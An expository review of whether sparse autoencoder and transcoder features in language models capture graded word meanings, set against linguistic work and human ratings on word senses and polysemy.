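# Can interpretability features match graded word meanings in language models?

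## Sparse features and graded word meanings

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers for each word. These numbers carry information about what the word means in that sentence, but nobody can read that information directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few parts, called features. They then give each feature a short label, such as "references to salt" or "terms related to sports injuries". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers tend to showcase SAEs with features for things that are plainly present or absent, such as Arabic script, but the meaning of an ordinary word is often less clear-cut.

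Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested SAEs on pairs of sentences that share a word. For the word "space", one sentence describes astronauts walking in outer space, another describes a group stopping at an open space in the jungle, and a third mentions the space between a man's teeth. Their dataset labels the jungle and teeth examples as one meaning, an area or gap, and outer space as another. A lexicographer who draws finer distinctions could count three meanings, since a clearing is an area a person can stand in, while the space between teeth is only a gap. "The space between the planets" is hard to classify under either count, because it names both a gap and a stretch of outer space.

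Many linguists doubt that words have a fixed list of senses, because people judge the similarity of two uses by degree. A use is one occurrence of a word in a particular context. A word's meaning is graded when its uses resemble one another, or fit a sense, to varying degrees. It is non-segmentable when nobody can sort the uses into separate senses without drawing arbitrary boundaries. A word with a graded meaning can still have clear clusters of uses, as "space" probably does, with uses about the planets falling somewhere between the clusters.

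### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a starting vector. "Space" gets the same starting vector in all three sentences, apart from information about its position. The vectors become different as they pass through the model's layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe this computation in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In each layer, an attention step adds information from the preceding tokens to the vector, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds the result of a further computation. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of all the earlier contributions, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, either in the residual stream or inside the MLP.

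Older systems such as Word2vec gave each word one vector, whatever the context. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, give each occurrence of a word its own vector (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). Three uses of "space" therefore have three vectors, and a researcher can measure how far apart they are.

Attention in these models reaches only backwards. In "The space between his teeth", only "The" comes before "space", so the activation at "space" contains no information about the teeth. To take the whole sentence into account, an experimenter has to use the activation from a later point, such as a second mention of the word.

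Most interpretability work assumes that concepts are directions in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as treating an activation as a sum of several directions, each multiplied by a number for how much of its concept is present. The best-known evidence for it comes from Word2vec, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Because the multiplier can be large or small, a direction can represent degree, but only along one line.

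A model seems to need far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it fits them in by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. For example, three arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, can stand for concepts A, B and C. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −0.5 each. Discarding negative readings leaves only the correct reading for A, so the sheet can store three concepts in two dimensions without error when one is present at a time. But if A and B are both present at strength 1, the readings along A and B each fall to 0.5. The scheme therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Otherwise, a reading of 0.5 along A could mean that A is present at half strength or that A and B are both present at full strength,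 which makes it hard to interpret such readings as degrees of meaning.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that brought SAEs to wide attention, describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model, one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition may not be the whole cause, though, because responding to several inputs can lower a model's loss even when directions aren't crowded. The paper gives the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one input, and falls to ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two.

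### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. It takes in an activation x and passes it through an encoder, which produces one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is the code, the full list of feature strengths for that activation. No strength can be negative, so a scale with two opposite ends, such as hot and cold, will generally need at least two features. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

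x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of one feature, and M is the number of features, which is much larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer with 512 neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on 8 billion activations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used up to 16 million features for GPT-4.

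With so many features available, a network could rebuild its input in endless uninformative ways. Training therefore pushes two quantities down together:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Neither term refers to meaning, and nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should learn. Researchers hope that if only a few features are active at once, those features will be ones people can understand. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 1% of the features in a typical SAE are active on any one input, which is about 160 at most in a dictionary of 16,384.

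The L1 penalty lowers feature strengths, which matters for graded meaning. If an activation needs just one feature, at true strength a, the loss for an estimated strength f is (a − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the estimate is too low by λ/2, and a true strength below λ/2 comes out as zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths for each activation, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. JumpReLU, another common choice, gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

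All three methods remove weak activity, though in different ways. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage of TopK, because random examples of a feature's activity then look more alike. That is reasonable if weak activity is noise, but if it marks a marginal use of a word, removing it discards some of what researchers studying graded meaning want to measure.

Some of the relevant experiments use transcoders instead of SAEs. Transcoders have the same parts as SAEs and, according to Dunefsky and colleagues, differ only in their training target. An SAE reconstructs its input vector, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. A cross-layer transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, also predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for transcoders but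 acknowledges an advantage of SAEs, which is that researchers can train them directly on the residual stream, whereas a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate.

The choice between SAEs and transcoders seems to have little effect on what the features mean. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Grindrod expects a difference of emphasis, with transcoder features more focused on whatever the MLP in question works on. Researchers can now try both on the same models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2 release, which provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

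### Labels and what they leave out

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) divides the ways of naming them into two groups. Input-based methods collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they share. Output-based methods compare the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words the feature makes more likely. For one feature in the survey, the passages include a description of how cooking modifies starch, and the words include "food", "Foods" and "consumer", so "food" is a fair label.

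People rarely label features by hand any more. Kim and colleagues note that SAEs commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, while manual studies tend to stop at around a hundred. So one language model writes the labels and another scores them, with no correct answers to check the labels or scores against. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement self-referential and built their software to bring human judgment back into it.

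Most of these methods treat a feature as on or off. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, follow a common procedure. They show a language model 40 passages on which a feature is active, at a range of strengths, and ask it for an explanation. Then they give a model that explanation with 50 active and 50 randomly chosen inactive passages, and ask it to sort the active passages from the inactive ones. A passage on which the feature is barely active counts as much as one on which it is at full strength, so an explanation can get a perfect score without mentioning degree.

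The same habit shows in definitions. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) goes further by converting strengths to on or off before matching features with concepts. It also deliberately penalises a feature whose strength encodes several concepts, on the grounds that such a feature has not separated them properly. This standard is sensible for a word with distinct senses, but if a word's uses shade into each other, a feature with high strength at one end of the range and low strength at the other might describe them better, and the evaluation gives no credit for that.

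What a feature's activity indicates can depend heavily on its strength. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounts for 81% of all tokens on which the feature is active, but the share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its strength exceeds 5. The label "Arabic script" therefore fits the feature well only when it is strongly active.

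Here the weak activity is mostly something else, but weak activity can also look like a marginal case of the same thing. Grindrod gives an example from the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, using the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from the opening paragraph of *Moby Dick*. The most active feature on "growing" has the short human label "grow"/"grown". Its longer automatic label adds that the feature is stronger when "grow" refers literally to an increase in size or quantity, and that weaker activity extends to words like "rise" and "expand". On Melville's figurative "growing", the feature is at about 45% of its maximum. That fits a feature whose strength tracks how literal the growing is, though a single sentence can't establish this. The short label alone would give a reader no reason to consider the possibility.

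Quirke and colleagues tried to solve this problem by removing strengths, training SAEs and transcoders in which every feature is either 0 or 1. Labels fitted the average feature better, but the rebuilt activations were less accurate. Some features also appeared that were active on a huge share of tokens, one of them on more than half, with no pattern anyone could find. When the researchers weighted features by how often they are active, the ordinary versions scored slightly better. They hypothesize that the information previously held in weak strengths had moved into these very frequent features, but that information was not necessarily about shades of meaning. One of their ordinary features is active inside code documentation through the top seven tenths of its range, and in all sorts of contexts below that. Weak activity may reflect a marginal use or an unrelated one, and distinguishing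 them requires looking at the examples.

### Polysemantic neurons and polysemous words

The terms "polysemantic" and "polysemous" are easily confused. A polysemantic neuron or feature in a network responds to several unrelated things; the opposite is monosemantic. A polysemous word has several related meanings. Linguists contrast polysemy with homonymy, where the meanings are unrelated, as with the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. Minegishi and colleagues distinguish polysemantic from polysemous in a footnote, then connect the two in their test. They argue that polysemous words are a natural source of polysemantic activations, so a good SAE should have different features active on different meanings of a word.

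Polysemantic neurons and polysemous words are only loosely connected. The neuron that responds to citations and Korean text is polysemantic, though no polysemous word is involved. A feature that is active on every occurrence of "space", whatever the sense, is arguably monosemantic because it responds to a single word form, even though the word is polysemous. A feature that is active on both the jungle clearing and the gap between the teeth is faulty only if those are two meanings. In the dataset of Minegishi and colleagues, they are one meaning. Under a dictionary with finer sense distinctions, the same feature would count as a failure even though the network had not changed.

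Some features mix word senses in ways that look like faults on any account of word meaning. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports one feature that covers "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers, and another that covers "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too". The automatic label for the second feature mentions only excess, yet it scores 0.727 on a fuzzing test, in which a model judges whether a highlighted word belongs to the feature. The two narrower features that replace it in another SAE score 0.681 and 0.174. A label can evidently score well while missing one of the senses that a feature mixes. Gao and colleagues give a related case from earlier work on automatic labels, in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score.

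### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred uses of "space", computes the activation and the code for each, and asks whether the features match the word's meaning. Four results are possible.

The simplest possible result is one feature per sense. For the word "space", one feature is active on outer space and another on gaps and clearings, with little overlap. The "too" features in *MetaSAEs* show this pattern after a different training method separates them. This result scores well on tests with same-or-different labels, and it is correct for well-separated senses. But it is unclear whether "the space between the planets" should activate one feature, the other, or both at some strength. The result is also hard to interpret on its own. The model's activations may fall into distinct groups, or the SAE may have split a continuous range in two, similar to the feature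 splitting that researchers see when they train larger dictionaries.

A single feature's strength could also track degree. It would be strong on outer space, weaker on the gap between the planets and near zero on the gap between teeth. Grindrod's "grow" feature is a candidate. Confirming this would require examining the whole range of strengths, including the weak end, where the Arabic feature was mostly active on other things and where interference and sparsity rules both distort the numbers. Even in principle, a single number can only order uses along one line. The clearing, the gap between teeth and "the space of an hour" differ from outer space in different ways, and one strength cannot show which way.

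A group of features could match a graded word meaning if their joint pattern tracks where each use falls along the range of meanings. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many continuous concepts lie on manifolds, which are low-dimensional curved shapes in the model's activations. Days of the week, for example, form a loop. A small, fixed set of features may together reconstruct the whole shape, which they call capture, or different features may each cover one region of it, which they call tiling. Either way, the combined strengths of the features would show where a use of "space" falls. A label on any one feature would give little information about the word, so a researcher would have to find the group before interpreting it.

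The last possibility is that the activations contain graded structure that cannot be read from the features. Distances between the activations would match people's sense of which uses are alike, but no single feature or small group of features would show it. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its codes. However, that geometry may be spread across many overlapping features, a condition they call dilution and report finding in practice. Alternatively, the SAE may reconstruct the activations imperfectly and lose the faint differences between neighbouring uses. To distinguish this outcome from a model with no graded structure, the researcher needs to measure both the activations and the features on the same uses.

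## Human judgments of word senses

To decide whether features match the meaning of "space", a researcher needs a description of that meaning from people. This can be a dictionary's list of senses or ratings from ordinary speakers, and the two often differ. What the ratings measure also matters, because a word's meaning can be graded in several ways.

### Three kinds of gradedness

Two uses of a word can be more or less similar in meaning. For example, "space" in the sense of outer space seems closer to the space between the planets than to the space between someone's teeth. People can rate the similarity of each pair of uses with a number, without consulting a dictionary. Ten uses of a word make 45 such pairs.

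A single use can also fit several dictionary senses to different degrees. "The space between the planets" might fit "outer space" well and "gap" fairly well. Ratings of fit depend on the list of senses, so using another dictionary would change them. A use that fits two senses is not necessarily a borderline case of either. For example, a deliberate pun fits two senses perfectly, which shows that senses can overlap but not that their boundaries are gradual.

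Scalar words such as "tall" are graded because the things they describe vary. A tall child and a tall tower have very different heights, yet most people would probably accept that "tall" means the same thing in both phrases. Trott and Bergen (2023) make a similar point in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* with "big building" and "big ant". They treat "big" as underspecified, meaning that it has one general sense and context fills in the rest. They contrast this with "port", which has different meanings in "delicious port" and "windy port".

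A feature that activates more strongly for towers than for cottages might track height, but it would give no evidence about how many senses "tall" has. The rating studies below measure similarity and fit, so they don't provide human judgments of scalar meaning to compare with such a feature.

### Linguistic tests for separate senses

Linguists have tried to settle how many senses a word has by testing which sentences sound acceptable. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 1997) describes one of the more successful tests. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a weapon, but it can't have the crossed reading, in which they brought one of each, so "pike" has two senses. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is acceptable even if one man raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has a single sense that covers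 both.

These words are easy, and a useful test would also have to settle difficult ones. Kilgarriff looked for difficult words by comparing four learners' dictionaries and picking cases where the lexicographers had made different decisions. One is "bean", which can be something to plant in rows or something to cook. He leaves open whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" could mean that she bought plants and he bought food. He notes that a bean bought for planting is somewhere between the two readings, but that such a case doesn't stop the word from being ambiguous.

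Different tests can also give different numbers of senses for the same word. Trott and Bergen take an example from the linguist Kate Kearns. "Book" can refer to a text or a physical object. The two uses can take different modifiers, and a sentence can be true of one and false of the other, which suggests two senses. But in "I'm enjoying this book but I wish it had larger print", a single mention of "book" refers to both the text and the object, so by that test the word has one sense.

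Even a single test can give inconsistent results. Trott and Bergen report an example from Tuggy (1993) in which one person paints a portrait and another paints stripes on a road. It sounds odd to say that the first is painting and the second is too, so by this test "paint" has two senses. But the same combination becomes acceptable if the sentence is about how both people try to get the colour on evenly. According to Kilgarriff's summary, Geeraerts (1993) found that the tests contradict one another and that any one of them can give different results in different contexts.

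Word senses are hard to judge partly because people have to interpret a sentence before they can judge it. Kilgarriff discusses "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff", an example based on Geoffrey Nunberg's work. The sentence sounds odd, much as the crossed reading of "pike" does. A dictionary could explain the oddness by listing separate senses for a copy of a newspaper and the company that publishes it, but it would then have to list every other kind of thing the word can refer to, and the list would never be complete. The oddness may instead come from general reasoning about the sentence, and Kilgarriff sees no way to tell where word meaning stops and that reasoning begins.

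Kilgarriff's alternative starts from what lexicographers do. They collect a word's occurrences in a large body of text, group those that have much in common, work out what each group shares, and write a definition. On this account, the occurrences are the basic facts, and a sense is a group that somebody has made for some purpose. A translator, for instance, needs to separate the uses that call for different words in the other language. Kilgarriff argues that there are no word senses without a purpose. A word is ambiguous when its uses fall into entirely distinct clusters and vague when the clusters are less distinct, and he sees no reason to expect a clear line between the two.

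Even a word with a single dictionary sense has uses that don't quite fit its definition. Kilgarriff examined 715 examples of "handbag" and found a couple of dozen that fit the definition poorly or not at all, many of which involved Margaret Thatcher or handbags used as weapons. Dictionaries leave out most such uses because they are rare or because a reader can work them out from the ordinary meaning. Publishers also need a clear list of senses, since buyers expect a dictionary to settle arguments.

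Kilgarriff's argument weakens the idea of one correct list of senses more than it weakens the idea that uses form clusters, because his own account requires some uses to be closer together than others. He describes clustering as a metaphor in which occurrences are points in space with measurable distances between them. Ratings from ordinary speakers are a way to measure those distances.

### Ratings of senses and uses

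Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009), in *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*, collected ratings from people with no training in telling senses apart. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2013), they added a second round with more raters. In one task, raters judged how well each of a word's senses in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, applied to the word in a given sentence. In the other, they judged how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences. Both tasks used a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical).

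| Task | Raters | Material | Average agreement between two raters | Ratings of 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of senses, round 1 | 3 | 430 uses of 11 words | 0.50 | 39% |
| Fit of senses, round 2 | 8 | 260 uses of 26 words | 0.60 | 20% |
| Similarity of uses, round 1 | 3 | 1,521 pairs, 34 words | 0.55 | 52% |
| Similarity of uses, round 2 | 8 | 1,170 pairs, 26 words | 0.62 | 39% |

The agreement figures are rank correlations, which equal 1 if two people put the items in the same order and are near 0 if their orders are unrelated. Values of 0.5 to 0.6 show that the raters' judgments had something in common but still varied considerably from person to person. Averaging several people's ratings gives a more stable target than using one person's. In the second round of similarity ratings, each rater's correlation with the average of the others was between 0.58 and 0.82.

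One sentence from the second round describes how easy it is to "dismiss our actions as irrelevant". All eight raters gave a 5 to the sense "bar from attention or consideration". For the sense "declare void", six raters gave a 1 and two gave a 4. The average of 1.75 suggests a slight fit, although none of the raters judged it that way. An intermediate average can come from disagreement between people who each see a sharp distinction. Such disagreement can't account for all the intermediate values, because every rater sometimes used the middle of the scale. Still, anyone comparing features with averaged ratings should check the individual ratings too.

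Individual raters also gave the top score of 5 to more than one sense of the same use, in 46% of cases in the first round and 30% in the second. Multiple senses are much rarer in older datasets where annotators chose the best sense (0.3% in one and 8% in another). The instructions probably explain part of the difference, so single labels in a dataset partly reflect a request for one label. In the second round, half the raters had already done a task that asked for a single best sense. They gave multiple 5s in 23% of cases, compared with 36% for those who did the graded task first.

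WordNet makes very fine distinctions, so people might have given high ratings to several entries they regarded as one sense. To test this, Erk and colleagues used OntoNotes, a project whose compilers merged WordNet senses into broader groups until annotators agreed about 90% of the time. If raters had such groups in mind, senses in the same group should get similar ratings, and two senses from different groups should rarely both get high ratings. In the second round, however, 16% of the sentences had average ratings of at least 4 for two or more senses from different groups. In 30%, one sense had an average of at least 4 while another in the same group had 2 or less.

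Across the ten sentences with "dismiss", uses that raters thought fitted the sense "bar from attention" tended not to fit "cause or permit a person to leave" (the ratings had a correlation of −0.61). But both senses fitted a sentence that advises readers to thank their inner "Gremlin" for its opinion and then dismiss it, with average ratings of 3.25 and 4.125. The Gremlin is both a voice to ignore and a character to send away. Merging the two senses for every sentence because of this one would misrepresent the others.

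The two tasks gave closely related results. Erk and colleagues treated each use's ratings on all the word's senses as a list of coordinates and calculated the distance between each pair of uses. In the second round, these distances correlated at −0.82 with the direct similarity ratings (negative because a larger distance means less similarity). Graded ratings on several imperfect senses together captured much of the information in the similarity judgments.

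Comparing ratings with distances between activations also assumes that the ratings behave like distances. For any three uses A, B and C, the distance from A to C should never exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Erk and colleagues checked this triangle inequality by converting each average similarity s into a distance 6 − s. It held for 99.2% of the triples in the first round and for all triples in the second.

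The check is fairly lenient, though, because it gives identical uses a distance of 1. If the similarity is 4.5 for A and B, 4.5 for B and C, and 3.5 for A and C, the distances are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the triple passes. If distance were defined as 5 − s, which puts identical uses at 0, the distances would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the triple would fail. The result supports treating similarity as roughly a distance, but it doesn't show that meanings are continuous, because a word with two separate senses, where every pair gets either a 5 or a 1, would also pass.

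### Graded ratings and clusters

Intermediate ratings do not by themselves show that a meaning is non-segmentable. Suppose people rate every pair among four uses of a word, A to D, and do the same for a second word:

| | A–B | B–C | A–C | A–D | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second word | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Both words have three pairs of uses rated 4, two rated 2 and one rated 1, so the distribution of ratings is the same. But for the first word, A, B and C resemble one another and D is unlike all of them, which makes the boundary obvious. The uses of the second word form a chain in which each resembles the next, but the two ends have little in common. A lexicographer who divides the chain into two senses has to separate at least one pair rated 4.

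Telling these cases apart requires the whole pattern of ratings. A word usage graph can show this pattern, with each use drawn as a point and each rated pair as a line weighted by its rating. Strongly connected groups with weak lines between them suggest separate senses, while the second word would appear as a chain of points.

McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk (2016), in *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, use the term partitionability for how well a word's uses divide into senses, which they treat as a matter of degree. They propose to measure it through clusterability, which is how much structure a set of data has and therefore how easy it is to cluster. They use people's agreement on the usage-similarity ratings as an independent sign of which words divide well. This is plausible, since uses that fall into clear groups should be easy to compare. But agreement is an indirect sign, because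 people could agree that every pair of a word's uses deserves a 3 even though the uses form no clusters.

Ratings from 2013 give a rough idea of which words divide well. Erk and colleagues sorted the second-round sentences by the broad sense that most raters had chosen, then compared the average similarity of pairs in the same group with that of pairs in different groups. The averages over all words were 4.0 and 1.9 with the OntoNotes groups, which is a wide gap. Individual words varied a great deal:

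| Word | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| fix (verb) | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| fire (verb) | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| call (verb) | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| account (noun) | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| dismiss (verb) | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| shed (verb) | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| new (adjective) | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The groups for "new" use a different scheme, based on the senses in an Oxford dictionary. All the figures probably make the groups look a little better than they are, because Erk and colleagues left out sentences for which no single sense was the most popular choice, and those may well be the hardest uses to classify. Each word also had only ten sentences, so some averages are based on few pairs.

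People's ratings closely follow the dictionary groups for "fire" and "fix". For "new", the dictionary draws a distinction that the ratings don't reflect, so a feature that matches people's judgments could fail a dictionary-based test.

The harder words are those whose groups are close in meaning or don't match people's judgments of similarity. "Dismiss" has one group for refusing to consider something and another for sending someone away, and the average similarity across them is 2.6. For "shed", people rated pairs from different groups as more alike than pairs from the same group. Regrouping might help, since a single group contains both trees that shed leaves and a man who sheds his image as a pushy boss. But the OntoNotes compilers tried several divisions of "leave" and never reached 90% agreement.

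Ranking words by how much raters disagreed gives a different list of hard words. The highest and lowest of the eight similarity ratings for a pair differed by an average of 1.33 points for "fire", 3.16 for "neat" and 3.58 for "function", out of a possible 4. Raters often judged literal and metaphorical uses of "neat" to be similar. For example, they gave an average rating of 4.0 to a pair in which scholars make "messy reality neater" and hedgerows give a landscape a neat appearance. Raters disagreed so much about "function" that it would be hard to say what an SAE should match.

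These words make better tests for features than "bank" does. If features separate two senses of "fire", they match both the human ratings and the dictionary, so we can't tell which they reflect. With "dismiss", a pair of on-or-off features would miss the graded ratings for the Gremlin sentence, but features that varied in strength might capture them.

### Evidence for discrete senses

Homonyms such as "bank" are the clearest reason to keep discrete senses, because it is hard to think of an ordinary use halfway between the two meanings. According to *Are lexical representations graded or discrete?* (2024), most research on the mental lexicon assumes that homonyms have a separate entry for each meaning and that the related senses of a polysemous word share one entry. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that about 7% of English words are homonyms and about 84% are polysemous, so a theory of word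 meaning that works only for homonyms leaves out most of the vocabulary.

In 2021, Trott and Bergen published a set of relatedness ratings that covers both kinds of word. They wrote four short sentences for each of 112 words, two for each of two meanings. The sentences for "lamb", for example, include "marinated lamb" and "roasted lamb" for the meat, and "friendly lamb" for the animal. They used two dictionaries to decide whether the meanings counted as different senses and whether they were related. Participants then rated each of the six pairs of sentences on a five-point scale from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning". The scale appears to be numbered from 0 to 4, since some of the reported averages are below 1.

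For the 104 words that Trott and Bergen kept for later experiments, average relatedness was 3.53 for pairs with the same sense, 1.76 for polysemous pairs (different but related senses), and 0.44 for homonyms. Ratings varied much more among the polysemous pairs (standard deviation 1.11) than among the homonyms (0.37). The animal and meat senses of "lamb" were near the top of the polysemous range, and brain cells and prison cells were lower down. People evidently treat polysemy as a matter of degree, while they see homonyms as a fairly uniform group.

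Agreement was 0.79, higher than in the earlier studies, but the materials were also cleaner. Every sentence had one clear disambiguating word, and every word had two sentences on each side of a dictionary boundary. Trott and Bergen also dropped eight words because pairs that should have had the same sense got very low ratings. These choices suit an experiment about sense boundaries, but the ratings can't show how often ordinary uses fall between senses, because Trott and Bergen did not write sentences with in-between uses. The sentences that Erk and colleagues used are more informative on that point because they come from existing text.

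Relatedness ratings have another weakness as evidence for discrete senses. A scale with "same meaning" at one end may encourage people to think about dictionary categories that play no part in ordinary reading. Researchers have therefore looked for effects on memory and reading speed. Trott and Bergen describe a memory experiment by Klein and Murphy (2001), in which people who had seen "wrapping paper" were better at recognising "paper" in "shredded paper" than in "liberal paper". This result is consistent with separate senses, but also with a continuous space in which nearby uses are easier to connect, because wrapping paper has more in common with shredded paper than with a newspaper.

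Trott and Bergen's 2023 experiments were designed to separate the two explanations by measuring both distance and sense boundaries. Participants read a sentence and pressed a key to say whether it made sense, then did the same for a second sentence that used the same word. Reading the first sentence should make the second easier if the two meanings are close. To measure distance, Trott and Bergen compared the word's vectors for the two sentences in BERT, a language model from 2018. If meaning is purely continuous, this distance should be enough to predict responses, and a dictionary boundary should add nothing, whereas if the mind stores only discrete senses, the boundary should be enough.

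Both distance and the sense boundary helped predict people's responses. In the first experiment, 180 participants responded correctly to the second sentence 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Their correct responses took an average of 1,068 and 1,159 milliseconds, respectively. The boundary improved predictions of both speed and accuracy after Trott and Bergen accounted for distance. Distance improved predictions of speed, but not accuracy, after they accounted for the boundary. A second experiment with 187 participants gave the same pattern.

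After accounting for distance, neither experiment found that a boundary between unrelated meanings had a larger effect than one between related senses. Trott and Bergen acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two effects are equal. But it suggests that the case for discrete meanings extends beyond homonyms, since switching between the two senses of "lamb" also impairs performance.

Trott and Bergen propose that sense categories distort a continuous space, pulling uses with the same sense closer together and pushing uses with different senses further apart. People similarly hear a gradual change in a speech sound as a jump from one consonant to another. In the version they call sense distillation, all uses of a sense collapse into a single point, while in sense attraction, the uses move towards the centre but keep some of their differences. The results of a follow-up analysis fit attraction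 better, because responses were slower for uses that were further apart even when the sense stayed the same.

If this is right, one on-or-off feature per sense would match only part of how people judge word meanings. The features would also have to capture differences within a sense, through how strongly they activate or through additional features. A set of features that tracked only distance in meaning would miss the extra separation at the boundary between senses.

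The evidence for that extra separation depends on how well BERT measures distance. Trott and Bergen raise the objection that human meanings might form a continuous space with a different shape from BERT's. If BERT put two uses too close together, a dictionary boundary could improve the predictions just by correcting that error. They repeated the main analyses with ELMo, an older language model, but both models learned from text alone, while people also learn from experience, such as tasting lamb. They address the objection with further models that compare distances adjusted with and without dictionary information. The direct ratings are a safer target for testing an SAE because they don't rely on another language model to measure how far apart two uses are.

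## Theory and toy models of sparse features

If an SAE's features fail to match human ratings, the cause may be the SAE or the language model's activations. Toy models help distinguish these causes because researchers build the data themselves and so know the correct features. Toy models also show which patterns the SAE's training objective produces regardless of what the language model represents.

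### Word vectors as sums of senses

Researchers were breaking word meanings into sparse parts before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied systems such as Word2vec, which use one vector for all the meanings of a word like "tie". They concluded that this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had.

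The argument assumes a simplified model of how text is produced, in which each short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a random vector c. The probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector, so words that point in the direction of the topic are more likely. Arora and colleagues derive from this that a word's vector is a linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it, and that the transformation is the same for every word. They fitted the transformation on two thirds of a vocabulary and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means identical directions.

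The result about senses follows from averaging. Imagine that someone goes through all the training text, replaces each "tie" with "tie1" or "tie2" according to its sense, and trains a vector for each new word. If the senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, the contexts of "tie" are a mixture of two groups in those proportions, so

v_tie ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v_tie1 + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v_tie2

With 300 uses about clothing and 100 about drawn matches, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

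Arora and colleagues tested the formula on artificial words. They replaced each random pair of words with a single new word and trained a vector for it. The cosine similarity between the trained vectors and the predicted sums was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still 0.75 to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. These artificial words are homonyms, however, which are the easiest case. For real polysemous words, the researchers built rough sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and example sentences, then measured how close each word's vector came to some weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, which is far higher than chance would produce in 300 dimensions but leaves a good deal unexplained.

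Finding the senses without labels is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues addressed this by making all words share a limited set of directions. They used sparse coding to search for about 2,000 directions such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. A direction for clothing then has to work for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as for "tie". SAEs also use one set of directions for all inputs. The main difference is that an SAE's encoder computes the weights in one step, while sparse coding searches for them.

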